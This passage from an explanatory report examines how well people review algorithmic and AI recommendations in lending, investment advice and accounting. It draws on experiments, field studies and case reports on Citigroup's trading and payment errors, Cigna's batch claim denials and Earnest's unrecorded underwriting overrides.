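Telling officers to be more sceptical may help those who accept too much AI advice, but it will make those who already reject good advice reject more of it. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports that in a lending field experiment, selective overrides improved decisions, while excessive disagreement made them worse.

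The bank also has to decide what counts as a wrong recommendation. In the European experiment, the generic AI was better than the fair one at picking applicants who would repay, partly because it used gender and nationality. Whether its advice was good therefore depends on whether the aim is repayment or equal treatment of applicants. The professionals' bonuses depended only on performance, so anyone who rejected a discriminatory recommendation on principle could expect to lose money. A lender that pays its officers only for loans that perform gives them the same incentive.

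### Earlier experiments with loan predictions

Researchers had found similar problems before language models became common. For *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen had 732 people in the United States predict whether borrowers would default. The participants were workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, rather than loan officers. On average, they described themselves as slightly to moderately familiar with lending.

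The experiment used real loans that Lending Club had issued in 2015, about 26% of which had defaulted. Green and Chen trained a gradient boosting model on similar loans. Each participant read short descriptions of 40 loans and estimated each loan's risk of default in steps of ten percentage points. Some participants also saw the model's estimates.

Green and Chen scored each prediction as one minus the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, where default counts as 1 and repayment as 0. A participant who predicted a 30% risk would score 0.91 if the borrower repaid (1 − 0.3²) and 0.51 if the borrower defaulted (1 − 0.7²). Participants earned more for higher scores and could expect to earn the most by giving their honest estimate.

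| Who made the predictions | Average score |
|---|---|
| People without the algorithm | 0.757 |
| People who saw its prediction and then each outcome | 0.779 |
| People who saw its prediction | 0.802 |
| People who made their own prediction, then saw the algorithm's and could revise | 0.813 |
| The algorithm alone | 0.823 |

The algorithm helped people, but no group matched it. Answering 50% every time would score 0.75, and people without the algorithm barely did better. Answering 30% for every loan, without reading any of the descriptions, would have averaged about 0.806, slightly more than people scored with both the descriptions and the algorithm's predictions.

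Much of the algorithm's help may therefore have come from showing people how common default was, rather than which borrowers would default. This could also explain why, among people who made their own prediction before seeing the algorithm's, those initial predictions improved sharply after they had seen its estimate for just one loan. Experienced loan officers already know roughly how many borrowers default, so they might gain less from such a tool than these participants did.

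Participants also judged their own accuracy and the algorithm's badly. Afterwards, Green and Chen asked them how confident they had been and how accurate they thought the algorithm was. More confident people did not make better predictions in any of the five groups that saw the algorithm, and in two groups they made worse ones. Each person had seen a different set of 40 loans, so the algorithm had been more accurate for some people than for others, but those who had seen it perform better did not rate it as more accurate.

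Most participants had little basis for judging the algorithm or themselves, because they never learned what happened to the loans. Chance also accounts for much of the variation over only 40 loans. Both limitations would apply to many loan officers too. But the group that learned every outcome immediately was no better at either judgment.

A reviewer who can't judge an algorithm's overall accuracy might still notice when a particular prediction looks wrong. In the loan task, the group that saw which factors had raised or lowered each estimate did this to some extent, relying more on the algorithm when its predictions were better. The same kind of explanation had the opposite effect in a parallel task about criminal defendants, so it would be risky for a bank to rely on such explanations.

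### When a correct score changes the decision

An accurate score may also affect a decision in ways unrelated to its accuracy. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, separated estimating a risk from deciding whether that risk is acceptable, given everything else that matters. Reviewers usually take these two steps together. Supporters of risk scores generally assume that the scores improve the first step without changing the second.

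The experiment involved 2,140 laypeople and two kinds of decision, one of which was whether a government should lend people money for home improvements. Such loans exist partly to help applicants on low incomes, so refusing every risky loan would defeat their purpose. The researchers compared people's decisions at the same level of perceived risk, with and without an algorithm's score. Comparing only the final decisions would not have shown whether the score changed people's estimates of risk or their willingness to take it.

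People who saw the score predicted risk more accurately, but they also became more cautious at every level of perceived risk. This extra caution reduced government aid by 8.3%.

In the electrician's case, two officers might both believe he has a 4% chance of defaulting, one because she worked it out from the file and the other because she read "probability of default: 4%" on her screen. If loan officers respond as these laypeople did, the second officer is more likely to refuse him. The bank's usual checks would not find this problem, because the score is right and the officer has understood it. Even with no duty to lend for social reasons, a commercial bank loses money when it turns away borrowers who would have repaid.

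### Whether people learn to disregard poor advice

Noticing poor advice and making a better decision are separate skills. *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) describes an online laboratory experiment (Walter, Biermann and Horton, 2022) in which participants generally failed to identify incorrect recommendations and improve on them. The researchers then gave some participants a simple explanation of a biased algorithm. These participants were more likely to notice the bias, but on average their decisions did not improve.

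A loan officer could have the same difficulty. If she learns that the scoring model overestimates risk for self-employed applicants, she knows that the electrician's 4% is probably too high, but not whether the right figure is 3.5% or 2%. If she overcorrects, she may do more harm than the model's error would have done.

Feedback worked better. Participants who learned how their past decisions had turned out became better at both noticing the bias and making decisions. Walter's brief doesn't report how much they improved, so it doesn't show whether the gain would justify the cost to a bank.

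The result also seems to contradict Green and Chen's, in which people who learned each outcome made worse predictions than those who saw only the algorithm's estimate. This may be because one loan's outcome is weak evidence of whether an estimate was right. A borrower with a 30% risk will either default or repay, and neither result proves the estimate wrong. After the first loan, many of Green and Chen's participants began to answer as if they could know the outcome, and the share of 0% predictions almost tripled. Walter expects feedback to help most when the algorithm, the task and the reviewer all stay the same, which gives people time to see a pattern. A bank that updates its model every few months would not meet that condition.

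### How far short online tasks resemble a bank

Participants in these online experiments may have had little reason to be careful, because the stakes were low. A point in the European experiment was worth 4.3 cents, so a banker who followed the generic AI could expect to gain about 43 cents. Participants also didn't have to answer to customers or managers for bad decisions. Higher stakes might make reviewers check more thoroughly, but they might also make them follow the AI, because a decision that matches its recommendation is easier to defend. None of these experiments can show which effect would be stronger.

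Carelessness alone probably doesn't explain the European results. The researchers excluded 558 of the 1,512 bankers who began the task for failing questions about how it worked, and also removed those who finished unusually quickly or slowly. The remaining participants understood the rules and had presumably paid some attention, so they may have been more careful than the average bank employee.

Training is harder to assess, because the European participants' experience may have been of little use in the experiment. They worked in lending or hiring, and 44% had more than five years' experience. But every loan in the experiment tripled in value, so each borrower could afford to repay, and the bankers had to guess who would be willing to. A real loan officer spends much of her time assessing whether the borrower will have the money. In the follow-up workshops, participants thought the exercise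 was relevant to their work, but they questioned the choice of characteristics, the weight each received and the form of the AI's recommendations.

Green and Chen defend their use of laypeople by citing research in which financial professionals showed more loss aversion than laypeople, meaning a stronger tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. They add that laypeople in similar experiments used risk scores much as judges do in real courts. This evidence is a reason to doubt that training protects people from every bias, but it doesn't show that loan officers are as bad at predicting default as people recruited from a website.

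The main limitation of the lending experiments is that participants had no records to consult beyond the data the AI used. The European researchers deliberately gave the AI only the six characteristics that the professionals could also see. In Green and Chen's 2019 experiment, the model and the participants used the same seven facts about each loan. Participants couldn't open a bank statement or phone the applicant, so they could improve on the algorithm only by interpreting the same information better, which is what statistical models are good at.

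The results are therefore most relevant to the electrician's 4% score, which the officer can't check against any document. They are much less relevant to the language model's mistakes, which she can find by checking the documents. How often she would check them depends on her time and habits, and these experiments measured neither.

A bank could test its own loan officers more realistically by giving them old loan files with the original documents, along with AI recommendations that it knows to be right or wrong. Like Green and Chen, it would have to use loans that had already been approved, so it would learn little about applicants whom officers wrongly refuse. Walter proposes comparing the outcomes of human oversight with what would have happened if nobody had intervened, and argues that the EU should require such tests for high-risk AI.

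## Field data from lenders, advisers and accountants

In the lending experiments, no customer acted on the participants' decisions. Field studies follow lenders, advisers and accountants at work and record outcomes such as repayments and investors' returns. They can also show how customers respond to learning that a person has reviewed an AI's output.

### Investment advice with a banker's final say

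For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting its customers invest in personal loans. The investor lends money to a stranger, earns interest if the borrower repays, and loses money if the borrower defaults. The bank wanted to recommend whether customers should invest in each loan and rate its risk on a seven-step scale.

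The researchers produced this advice in two ways. For the pure AI version, they trained a neural network on about 1.06 million past loans from a lending website to predict default from seven facts, including the borrower's income, occupation and loan purpose. The model was right 73% of the time on loans outside its training data, and recommended investing whenever the expected payoff was better than keeping the money.

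For the other version, 27 experienced bankers from two branches each assessed ten of 24 loans, using the same seven facts as the model. Each banker first gave a recommendation and risk rating, then saw the AI's rating and made a final decision. The researchers hid the AI's recommendation on whether to invest, so that the bankers had to think about the risk instead of copying an answer. They picked two of each banker's recommendations at random and paid €10 for each correct one.

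The bankers moved closer to the AI's rating after seeing it, but their final recommendation still differed from the AI's in 30% of cases. On average they were right about three percentage points less often than the AI, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Yang and colleagues conclude that the bankers' involvement did not compromise quality, but with so few bankers, the result is compatible with accuracy anywhere from about eight points below the AI's to about two points above it.

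The researchers then chose ten of the loans to offer to customers and, for each one, used the advice that the bankers had given most often. The AI and the bankers were each right about seven of the ten, and they disagreed about two. The bankers had therefore corrected one of the AI's three mistakes and changed one of its seven right answers to a wrong one.

### Why customers followed the banker

In October and November 2021, research assistants approached customers visiting the two branches. The final analysis covers 130 of them. For each of the ten loans, each customer had €100 to invest or keep. They made a first choice, received advice and then chose again. At least one customer in ten received the real proceeds of one decision.

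The researchers randomly divided the customers into three groups. The first received the AI's advice. The second received the bankers' advice and was told that a banker had worked with an AI. The third received the same advice as the second but was told only about the banker.

Customers were 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow advice from a banker with an AI than advice from the AI alone, after adjustment for differences in the advice and the customers. On the four loans where both sources gave identical advice, customers followed it 79% of the time when a banker was involved and 68% when it came from the AI alone. The banker made the most difference on riskier loans.

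Customers benefited from following the advice because most of it was right. Yang and colleagues estimate that the banker's involvement raised customers' final payoffs by about 45%, almost entirely through the riskier loans. The estimate is based on the logarithms of the payoffs, which gives near-total losses a lot of weight, so the average payoff in euros did not necessarily rise by 45%.

Customers seem to have followed the banker for some reason other than expecting better advice. Those who heard only about a banker followed the advice about as often as those who also knew about the AI, so having two advisers was not the attraction. In a 2024 online experiment, the researchers gave 87 people identical advice and told them all it was right about 70% of the time. Participants still followed it somewhat more often if a banker had been involved, although they had earlier guessed that a banker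 would be right less than 70% of the time. Among people who were unsure of their own choices, the banker's involvement increased emotional trust (how comfortable they felt relying on the adviser).

This is a risk for customers, since they could put the same trust in a banker who changes nothing. Suppose 1,000 customers receive the same wrong recommendation. If they respond as customers did to the four identical loans, about 680 will follow it when it comes from an AI and about 790 when a banker has approved it. Bankers would have to catch about 14% of wrong recommendations to keep the number of customers who follow bad advice from rising. Customers would also follow more of the good advice, so the overall effect depends on how accurate the advice is. Yang and colleagues warn that a human in the loop can encourage overreliance when the advice is poor, and they recommend that firms keep monitoring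 its quality.

### Lenders who know something the model doesn't

In a 2018 experiment, lenders could use their own knowledge of their customers, unlike the German bankers, who had only the information the AI had. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied 428 firms that supply goods to other businesses on credit. The firms subscribed to Credit2B, a service whose neural network predicted whether a customer would pay late and recommended a credit limit. Many firms restricted how far their staff could depart from the recommendation.

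Credit2B gave a random half of the lenders an on-screen slider to raise or lower the recommended limit, and told them to use it to add their expertise and private information. Lenders with the slider departed further from the model than the others did. They moved credit between customers through many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, but didn't lend more in total.

Over the next two months, late payment fell 13% more among customers of lenders with the slider than among those of other lenders. The whole improvement came from private companies without social media accounts. The slider made no measurable difference for listed companies or for private companies with social media accounts. Costello and colleagues conclude that human judgement helps when little information about a borrower is public.

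The lenders' files support this explanation. Lenders were more likely to have written comments about the customers for whom they departed furthest from the model. One lender noted that a customer had promised to pay eventually because the supplier had given it generous terms from the start. A model trained on payment records would not have access to that promise.

The slider made late payment worse among customers that many suppliers were competing for. The lenders may have accepted this risk to win business, since their orders grew 68% more than those of lenders without the slider. An override can be a poor prediction and still make commercial sense. But the order figures cover each lender's whole business, so they don't show whether the risky customers brought in the extra sales.

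The experiment used a 2018 model and only two months of results, and one of the researchers sat on Credit2B's advisory board. The slider didn't help with companies that had information online, which suggests that people have less to add as models take in more kinds of data.

In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses and whose loan officers make the final decision after seeing an AI's recommendation. The officers added more profit when they used soft information, meaning facts that are hard to record in a database, such as the story behind a lawsuit or whether the owner's family would help. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the company's or when they had reached the limit of what they could process.

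This arrangement is similar to the one in the electrician's case. The loan officer has a reason to depart from the 4% score if the electrician tells her that he has just signed a two-year contract with a housebuilder, but she may only be adding noise if she departs from it because he seems trustworthy.

### Ambiguous cases

Many lenders have staff review only the unclear applications. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (HIIG, 2025), an interview-based case study from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, describes this practice. The software often works like a traffic light, where green means approval, red means refusal, and yellow sends the application to a risk analyst, who makes the final decision. Most of these systems use fixed rules rather than AI, but the division of work would be much the same with an AI score.

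One adviser told HIIG that he would never have expected the bank to offer a mortgage to parents on parental leave, but a caseworker told him that their situation was understandable and that he should process the application manually. A rule based on current income treats these parents like people with permanently low earnings, whereas an analyst can ask when they will return to work and what they will earn. Analysts can also consider collateral not covered by the rules, such as a property.

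HIIG did not measure whether the borrowers whom analysts approved repaid their loans, so the interviews show what kinds of facts people can add but not how often their decisions are better than the system's. HIIG also found that some employees didn't know whether their system used AI or fixed rules. Staff who don't understand a system may accept its recommendations uncritically or question them too much. Prejudice against certain life circumstances can also affect their judgement, so an analyst who is free to help a family on parental leave can also treat another family unfairly.

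The traffic light determines which cases count as ambiguous. If the parents' application comes up red, front-desk staff have no authority to approve it, and an analyst may never see it. The family then depends on an employee thinking to ask for an exception.

### Difficult cases and competing incentives

A large experiment with car loans provides evidence against sending difficult cases to people. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) studied a large American lender that introduced automated underwriting in 2013, using software to decide whether to lend and on what terms. The lender randomly assigned about two million applications to either the software or its human underwriters, and made about 140,000 loans.

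The software's loans were 10.2% more profitable, with an average profit of about 29% compared with 26% for the human underwriters' loans. Their default rate was 1.6 percentage points lower, and their interest rates were 0.44 points higher. The experiment compared people working alone with software working alone, so it doesn't measure how well people review an AI's recommendations.

The later published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that human underwriters and software performed about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, the underwriters did much worse, while the software's performance stayed fairly steady.

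This seems to conflict with HIIG's view that people are most useful in unclear cases because the two studies mean different things by a difficult case. Jansen and colleagues called a loan complex if default was hard to predict from the data. The parents on leave were a difficult case because the rules ignored an important fact that an employee could easily find out. As in the lending experiments, people gained little from weighing the same numbers as the model, so a bank should send a difficult case to a person only if that person can learn something that isn't in the model's data.

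The car loans also show how incentives can distort discretion. The lender required exceptions and higher interest rates for high-risk borrowers whose loan was more than 125% of the car's value. Car dealers could offer the same application to several lenders, so an underwriter who wanted to win the business had a reason to favour risky borrowers just under that limit. Human underwriters approved more loans to these borrowers and charged them lower rates than the software did. After three years, the software's loans just below the limit had a default rate eight percentage points lower than the human underwriters'.

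A manager who looked only for broken rules would have missed this, because each loan was within the limit. Similarly, bank officers who review an AI's recommendations may override more of its refusals than the facts justify if their bonuses depend on how much they lend.

Human judgement may be worth more when conditions change suddenly. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) compares automated and human underwriting of American car loans before and after the COVID-19 pandemic began. The lenders didn't assign loans to the two methods at random, but their use of automation rose sharply at certain credit scores. Borrowers just above and below such a score are nearly alike, so Khoei could compare how their loans turned out.

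Khoei found no significant difference in defaults between automated loans and loans underwritten by people before the pandemic, but automated loans defaulted more often afterwards. The models had been trained on data from a stable period, and credit scores had become misleadingly high because many lenders were letting borrowers postpone payments. Human underwriters responded by making smaller and shorter loans. Fully automated lenders also did worse than lenders that used both methods, mainly on loans to borrowers with low incomes or low credit scores.

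Lenders that used both models and human underwriters sent only modestly more applications to people during the pandemic, because their underwriters were already busy and hiring took time. A bank that wants people to take over when its model fails therefore has to employ and train them beforehand. This evidence comes from a single crisis, so human underwriters might not adapt as well to the next one.

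### Wrong refusals leave no trace

Banks and researchers can judge overrides that approve a loan much more easily than overrides that refuse one, because nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Suppose an officer approves 50 applicants whom the AI recommended refusing, and ten of them default. She also refuses 50 applicants whom the AI recommended approving, of whom 40 would have repaid. The bank's records will show the ten defaults on loans she approved, but not that 40 of the people she refused would have repaid. If the bank judges her by those records, she will learn to refuse more people.

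The missing outcomes can also affect the AI, because a model trained on the bank's past loans learns only from people who were approved. If officers have long refused self-employed applicants who would have repaid, the data contain few examples that could correct the mistake.

Random assignment let Jansen and colleagues fairly compare the loans that people and software made, but they couldn't observe how rejected applicants would have repaid. The German savings bank experiment and Green and Chen's experiment have the same gap because they used only loans that somebody had already funded. A lender can sometimes learn from a credit agency how an applicant it refused repaid another lender, but that loan may have been smaller or had a different interest rate.

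Researchers can learn about some refused applicants by comparing the loans made by strict and lenient staff. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2019) did this with records from a high-cost British lender that assigned applications to its loan examiners more or less at random. Suppose two examiners each see 100 similar applicants, and the strict one approves 60 while the lenient one approves 70. If the strict examiner's loans earn £6,000 in total and the lenient one's earn £6,500, the ten extra borrowers, whom the strict examiner would have refused, are worth about £50 each on average. The method assumes that the lenient examiner would approve everyone the strict one would.

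The same comparison can reveal bias. If the extra loans to immigrants are profitable while the extra loans to other people only break even, examiners have been holding immigrants to a higher standard. Dobbie and colleagues found significant bias against immigrants and older applicants when they measured long-run profit. The lender evaluated its examiners on a short-run measure that did not show this bias, so an examiner could turn away profitable customers from these groups without hurting her evaluation.

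A bank could use this method on officers who review AI recommendations, provided it assigned their files at random and had enough of them. But it would learn nothing about applicants whom even the most lenient officer refuses unless it lent to a few of them and accepted some losses.

### Accountants and confidence scores

Bookkeeping mostly avoids this problem, because an auditor can compare an entry with its invoice months later. For a 2025 study of accountants who use generative AI, Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT surveyed 277 accountants and analysed records from 79 small and mid-sized firms. The firms' software sorts transactions into categories such as payroll or meals, and a person can correct the result.

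Murray (2025) reports in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff* that accountants who used AI finalised their monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner and kept records that were 12% more detailed. They also supported 55% more clients a week, according to a passage from the study reproduced in the blog post *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025).

None of these figures measures errors. The measure of detail is the number of accounts a firm uses to categorise its transactions, and a ledger with many accounts can still have payments in the wrong ones. The firms had also chosen to use AI, so they may already have been better organised than others. Choi and Xie (2024) acknowledge this problem in the registration of their planned trial, *Human + AI in Accounting*. In a small pilot experiment, they gave AI assistance to randomly chosen participants,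 who categorised transactions faster and more accurately, according to the blog post.

The software in the study attaches a confidence score to its suggestions. Murray writes that senior accountants tended to step in when the score dropped, while junior staff were more likely to accept suggestions marked as uncertain. Experienced accountants also used AI more than others for simple categorisation and less for accruals, which are income or costs that a firm records before any money moves. Choi and Xie note in MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* that accountants in general still tended to follow the AI's suggestions on uncertain transactions.

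Having people step in when the AI's confidence is low works only if the AI is wrong more often in those cases. *Categorising SME Bank Transactions with Machine Learning and Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) tested a model for which this was true. The model put 73% of small businesses' bank transactions in the right category, but was right about 89% of the time on the half it was most confident about. In 1,000 transactions, it would make about 265 errors, about 208 of them in the less confident half. An accountant who checked only that half would see 78% of the errors, and the other 57 would go unreviewed.

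The right category was among the model's top two choices about 90% of the time, so an accountant who saw both might correct an error faster than one who saw only the first.

Other confidence scores are much less useful. *SenseAI* (2026) describes 1,439 AI judgements about financial sentiment, meaning whether a piece of news is good or bad for an investment. Most came from GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI. People corrected judgements with 70% confidence about as often as those with 60%. Nearly all the scores fell within a narrow range, which would make any relationship between confidence and correction rates harder to detect. But an accountant who used scores like these to decide which entries to check would do little better than by picking them at random. Before a firm relies on such scores, its staff should check a random sample of entries at each confidence level to see whether the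 error rates differ.

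## Case reports of financial checks that failed

Regulators' notices, court filings and press investigations sometimes show what a reviewer had in front of her when she missed an error. Field studies mostly report averages, which leave out this detail.

In each of the Citigroup cases below, people entered the wrong instructions into ordinary banking software, and no AI was involved. The cases are relevant because the safeguards that failed, on-screen warnings and approval by a second person, are ones banks also use when a person decides whether to act on an AI's draft.

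### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London securities business tried to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes the next 15 minutes almost minute by minute, and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) adds detail about the alerts.

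One of the tools for building such an order was unavailable, so at 08:54 the trader entered it directly into the order system. The screen had one field for the order's value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the system created a basket of 349 stock orders worth $444 billion.

The trader then checked the size. The field they looked at normally multiplies the number of units by the index price, but the price feed was down, so the system used −1 as the price. The field showed −58,000,000, and the trader expected 58 million. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total, but the trader didn't look at them.

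In effect, the trader had compared the typed number with itself. The loan officer would make the same mistake if she checked the income on the electrician's form against the AI's summary instead of his tax return.

At 08:56 a box appeared listing 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. Traders can't override hard blocks, which accounted for 65 of the 711 warnings, but they can override the rest, which were soft warnings. The warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom of the list and gave no figure because of the missing price data. The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft warnings at once, and chose to override them without reading the whole list.

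A final box then showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". Orders began to reach the execution system at 08:56:40, so the trader spent at most about 40 seconds on the two boxes. Reading 711 warnings at one a second would have taken nearly 12 minutes.

Automatic controls stopped most of the basket, as the FCA's figures show:

| What happened | Stock orders | Value |
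|---|---|---|
| The trader entered the basket | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks cancelled orders | 58 | $248bn |
| The execution system refused orders | 7 | $7bn |
| The execution system suspended orders after they began to trade | 242 | $163bn |
| Orders stayed free to trade | 42 | $24.6bn |

The execution algorithm was also designed to spread its sales over the day. Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times what the trader had intended, and an index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes.

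The people monitoring the system did much less. The team that usually watched these orders was on leave, and another desk was covering for it. Within six seconds that desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders, on a screen that linked them all to one trader, but nobody escalated them. While the market fell, the desk phoned colleagues and read newswires to find out why. A second monitoring team used software that filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, 20 minutes after the episode ended, and got no reply.

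The trader found the error by accident after opening a separate risk screen at 09:07 to check that a junior colleague had booked the client's trade correctly. They expected a positive position of about $1.1 billion but saw a negative one of $800 million that was growing quickly. After several attempts, they cancelled the order at 09:10:30. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trade, and the two regulators later fined it a total of £61.6 million.

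Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013. The limit there was $4 billion, so the same control in London would have cancelled the whole order. London had only a soft warning at $100 million. Citigroup added the hard block in London 11 days after the trade.

### A $280 payment that became $81 trillion

Two years later, Citigroup mistakenly credited a client account, and a second person assigned to check the transaction missed the error. The fullest account is The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), a reprinted Financial Times investigation based on an internal report and accounts from people familiar with the event.

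In March 2024, Citigroup's sanctions screening stopped four payments, totaling $280, on their way to a customer's account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared them, but they stayed stuck in its system, so the technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field on that screen was prefilled with 15 zeros, which the employee needed to delete but didn't. A second official, assigned to check the entry, approved it for processing the next morning.

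Two Citigroup employees passed an entry for $81 trillion, some 540 times the bank's stock-market value, which *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025) puts at about $150 billion. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and found the entry 90 minutes after it was posted. Citigroup reversed it several hours later, and no money left the bank.

Citigroup says its controls worked. It told Lake that they had "promptly identified the inputting error" and that other controls would have stopped any money from leaving. That could be true even if the second check failed. The third employee had different evidence from the first two, because an absurd entry distorts the bank's balances whatever the payment screen looks like.

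It is less clear why the second official missed it. Anna Kooi of the advisory firm Wipfli suggested to Lake that training, alert thresholds or complacency might be to blame. The backup screen is another possible reason, since an official who rarely sees it may not know that the zeros must be deleted.

An earlier Citigroup error shows how several reviewers can miss the same mistake. In August 2020 the bank meant to send $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but sent about $900 million. Three people had entered, checked and approved the payment. The judge in the resulting lawsuit found that all three believed filling in one field would keep the loan's principal inside the bank, when the software required three fields. A warning appeared that money would leave the bank, but it gave no amount, and they expected the interest to leave anyway. Some lenders refused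 to return the money, and Citigroup spent two years in court.

### Cigna's batches of denials

Many American states expect a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest health insurers, were signing these refusals in bulk.

Cigna's PxDx system uses software to compare each claim with a list of tests and procedures that Cigna accepts for particular diagnoses. Cigna says the system automatically approves claims that have the correct diagnosis codes. According to former employees, it sends mismatches to a medical director employed by Cigna, a doctor who signs the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took about ten seconds.

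Internal documents showed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year. This would have taken her about 40 hours at the average speed, or 12,100 hours at six minutes per claim.

The arrangement made it profitable to refuse small claims. A conventional review could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had often paid such claims without looking at them. Cigna added a test for nerve damage to the list after its staff estimated in 2014 that this would lead it to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal.

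Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no previous deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the file and found the test justified. The second refusal suggests that speed wasn't the only problem, because that doctor had consulted the records and still required proof that only the test could provide.

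Cigna described the reporting as "biased and incomplete" and called it "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care. Alan Muney, the doctor whose team developed PxDx, told the reporters that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. He defended the system as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna was entitled to refuse.

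Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Cigna's lawyers called the article "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In March 2025, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California narrowed the case considerably in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter, and that three of the six plaintiffs had received none. The three offered no evidence to the contrary, so the court found that PxDx had not handled their claims and dismissed their complaints about it. Their apparent mistake illustrates how little customers can tell about who or what denied their claims.

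The other three may still argue that Cigna breached its duty to members of their health plans, and two of them may also rely on California's unfair competition law, according to the *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025). In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary and to speed up payment. In May 2026 the two sides were still gathering evidence under an *Order to Extend Interim Discovery Deadlines* (2026), and the court had not yet decided whether signing denials in batches breaks the plans' promise of review by a doctor.

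The 1.2-second figure measures only how long doctors spent, so many of the denials may still have been correct under the terms of the plans. But a doctor can't identify the wrong ones without opening the files.

### Earnest's unrecorded overrides

At the student lender Earnest Operations, by contrast, employees allegedly changed the models' recommendations freely. In July 2025, Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations about its lending, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). Earnest denies the allegations, and no court tested them because the case settled. The details come from the settlement, the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, which covers conduct at various times between 2014 and 2023.

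Earnest's models scored each applicant to recommend whether to lend and at what interest rate. The company's written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any exception. In practice, until 2018, individual underwriters could override both the lending decision and the rate. They had a five-page list of factors to consider, but no instructions on how to weigh them. An underwriter could, for example, offer a discount to someone with a job at a top law firm even if the score called for a higher rate.

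Some applicants with similar finances therefore got different outcomes. In internal messages, staff discussed underwriters' biases and worried that colleagues were misapplying adjustments. Earnest also had no established practice for recording overrides. Without such records, neither Earnest nor a regulator could tell whether the overrides had helped.

Until September 2017, Earnest's model for scoring student loan refinancing applications took into account the average default rate at the applicant's college. The attorney general alleges that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, and that Earnest never tested its models for such effects.

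Employees also had to explain refusals that they didn't understand. American law requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, and Earnest used a model to generate them. When the model failed to produce a reason, an employee had to work out why the separate lending model had refused the applicant, without any insight into how it had reached that result. Employees who manually refused applicants chose reasons from a drop-down menu, which sometimes omitted factors the models used, such as the applicant's type of degree. If the true reason was missing, they picked another, so some applicants received a wrong explanation.

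According to the attorney general, Earnest then designed a model for new student loans at least partly to reproduce its earlier lending decisions. If so, the underwriters' inconsistent judgements could have continued to affect applicants after the underwriters lost their discretion.

### What let the errors through

The cases support some explanations better than others.

| Cause | Where it appears | What remains uncertain |
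|---|---|---|
| Too many alerts | Citigroup's London order | Whether a short list would have stopped the trader |
| Too little time | Cigna | How many of the denials were wrong |
| Missing evidence | Citigroup's London order, Cigna, Earnest | How many decisions better evidence would have changed |
| No power to stop the action | No clear example | Whether reviewers noticed errors but had to let them pass |
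| Pay or targets that reward speed | Cigna | Whether doctors decided differently because of them |

The trader who entered the London order dismissed both a list of 711 warnings and a box that gave one plain total, more than 3,000 times too large, so habit may have mattered as much as the number of warnings. A desk that handles client trades worth about $1 billion probably exceeds a $100 million warning limit quite often, and overriding the warning is usually right. The regulators also wrote their accounts knowing the outcome, which makes the important warning look more conspicuous than it was.

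The PRA describes an earlier incident at the same firm in which the sequence of the alerts mattered more than their number. In May 2018 a client wanted Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, to move a holding from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. The desk that monitored rejections saw the rejected purchase, split it up and sent orders for two million shares to the closing auction. It saw the rejected sale only after the auction had ended. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The monitoring software had not linked the two orders or ranked alerts by size, so employees worked through the alerts in sequence.

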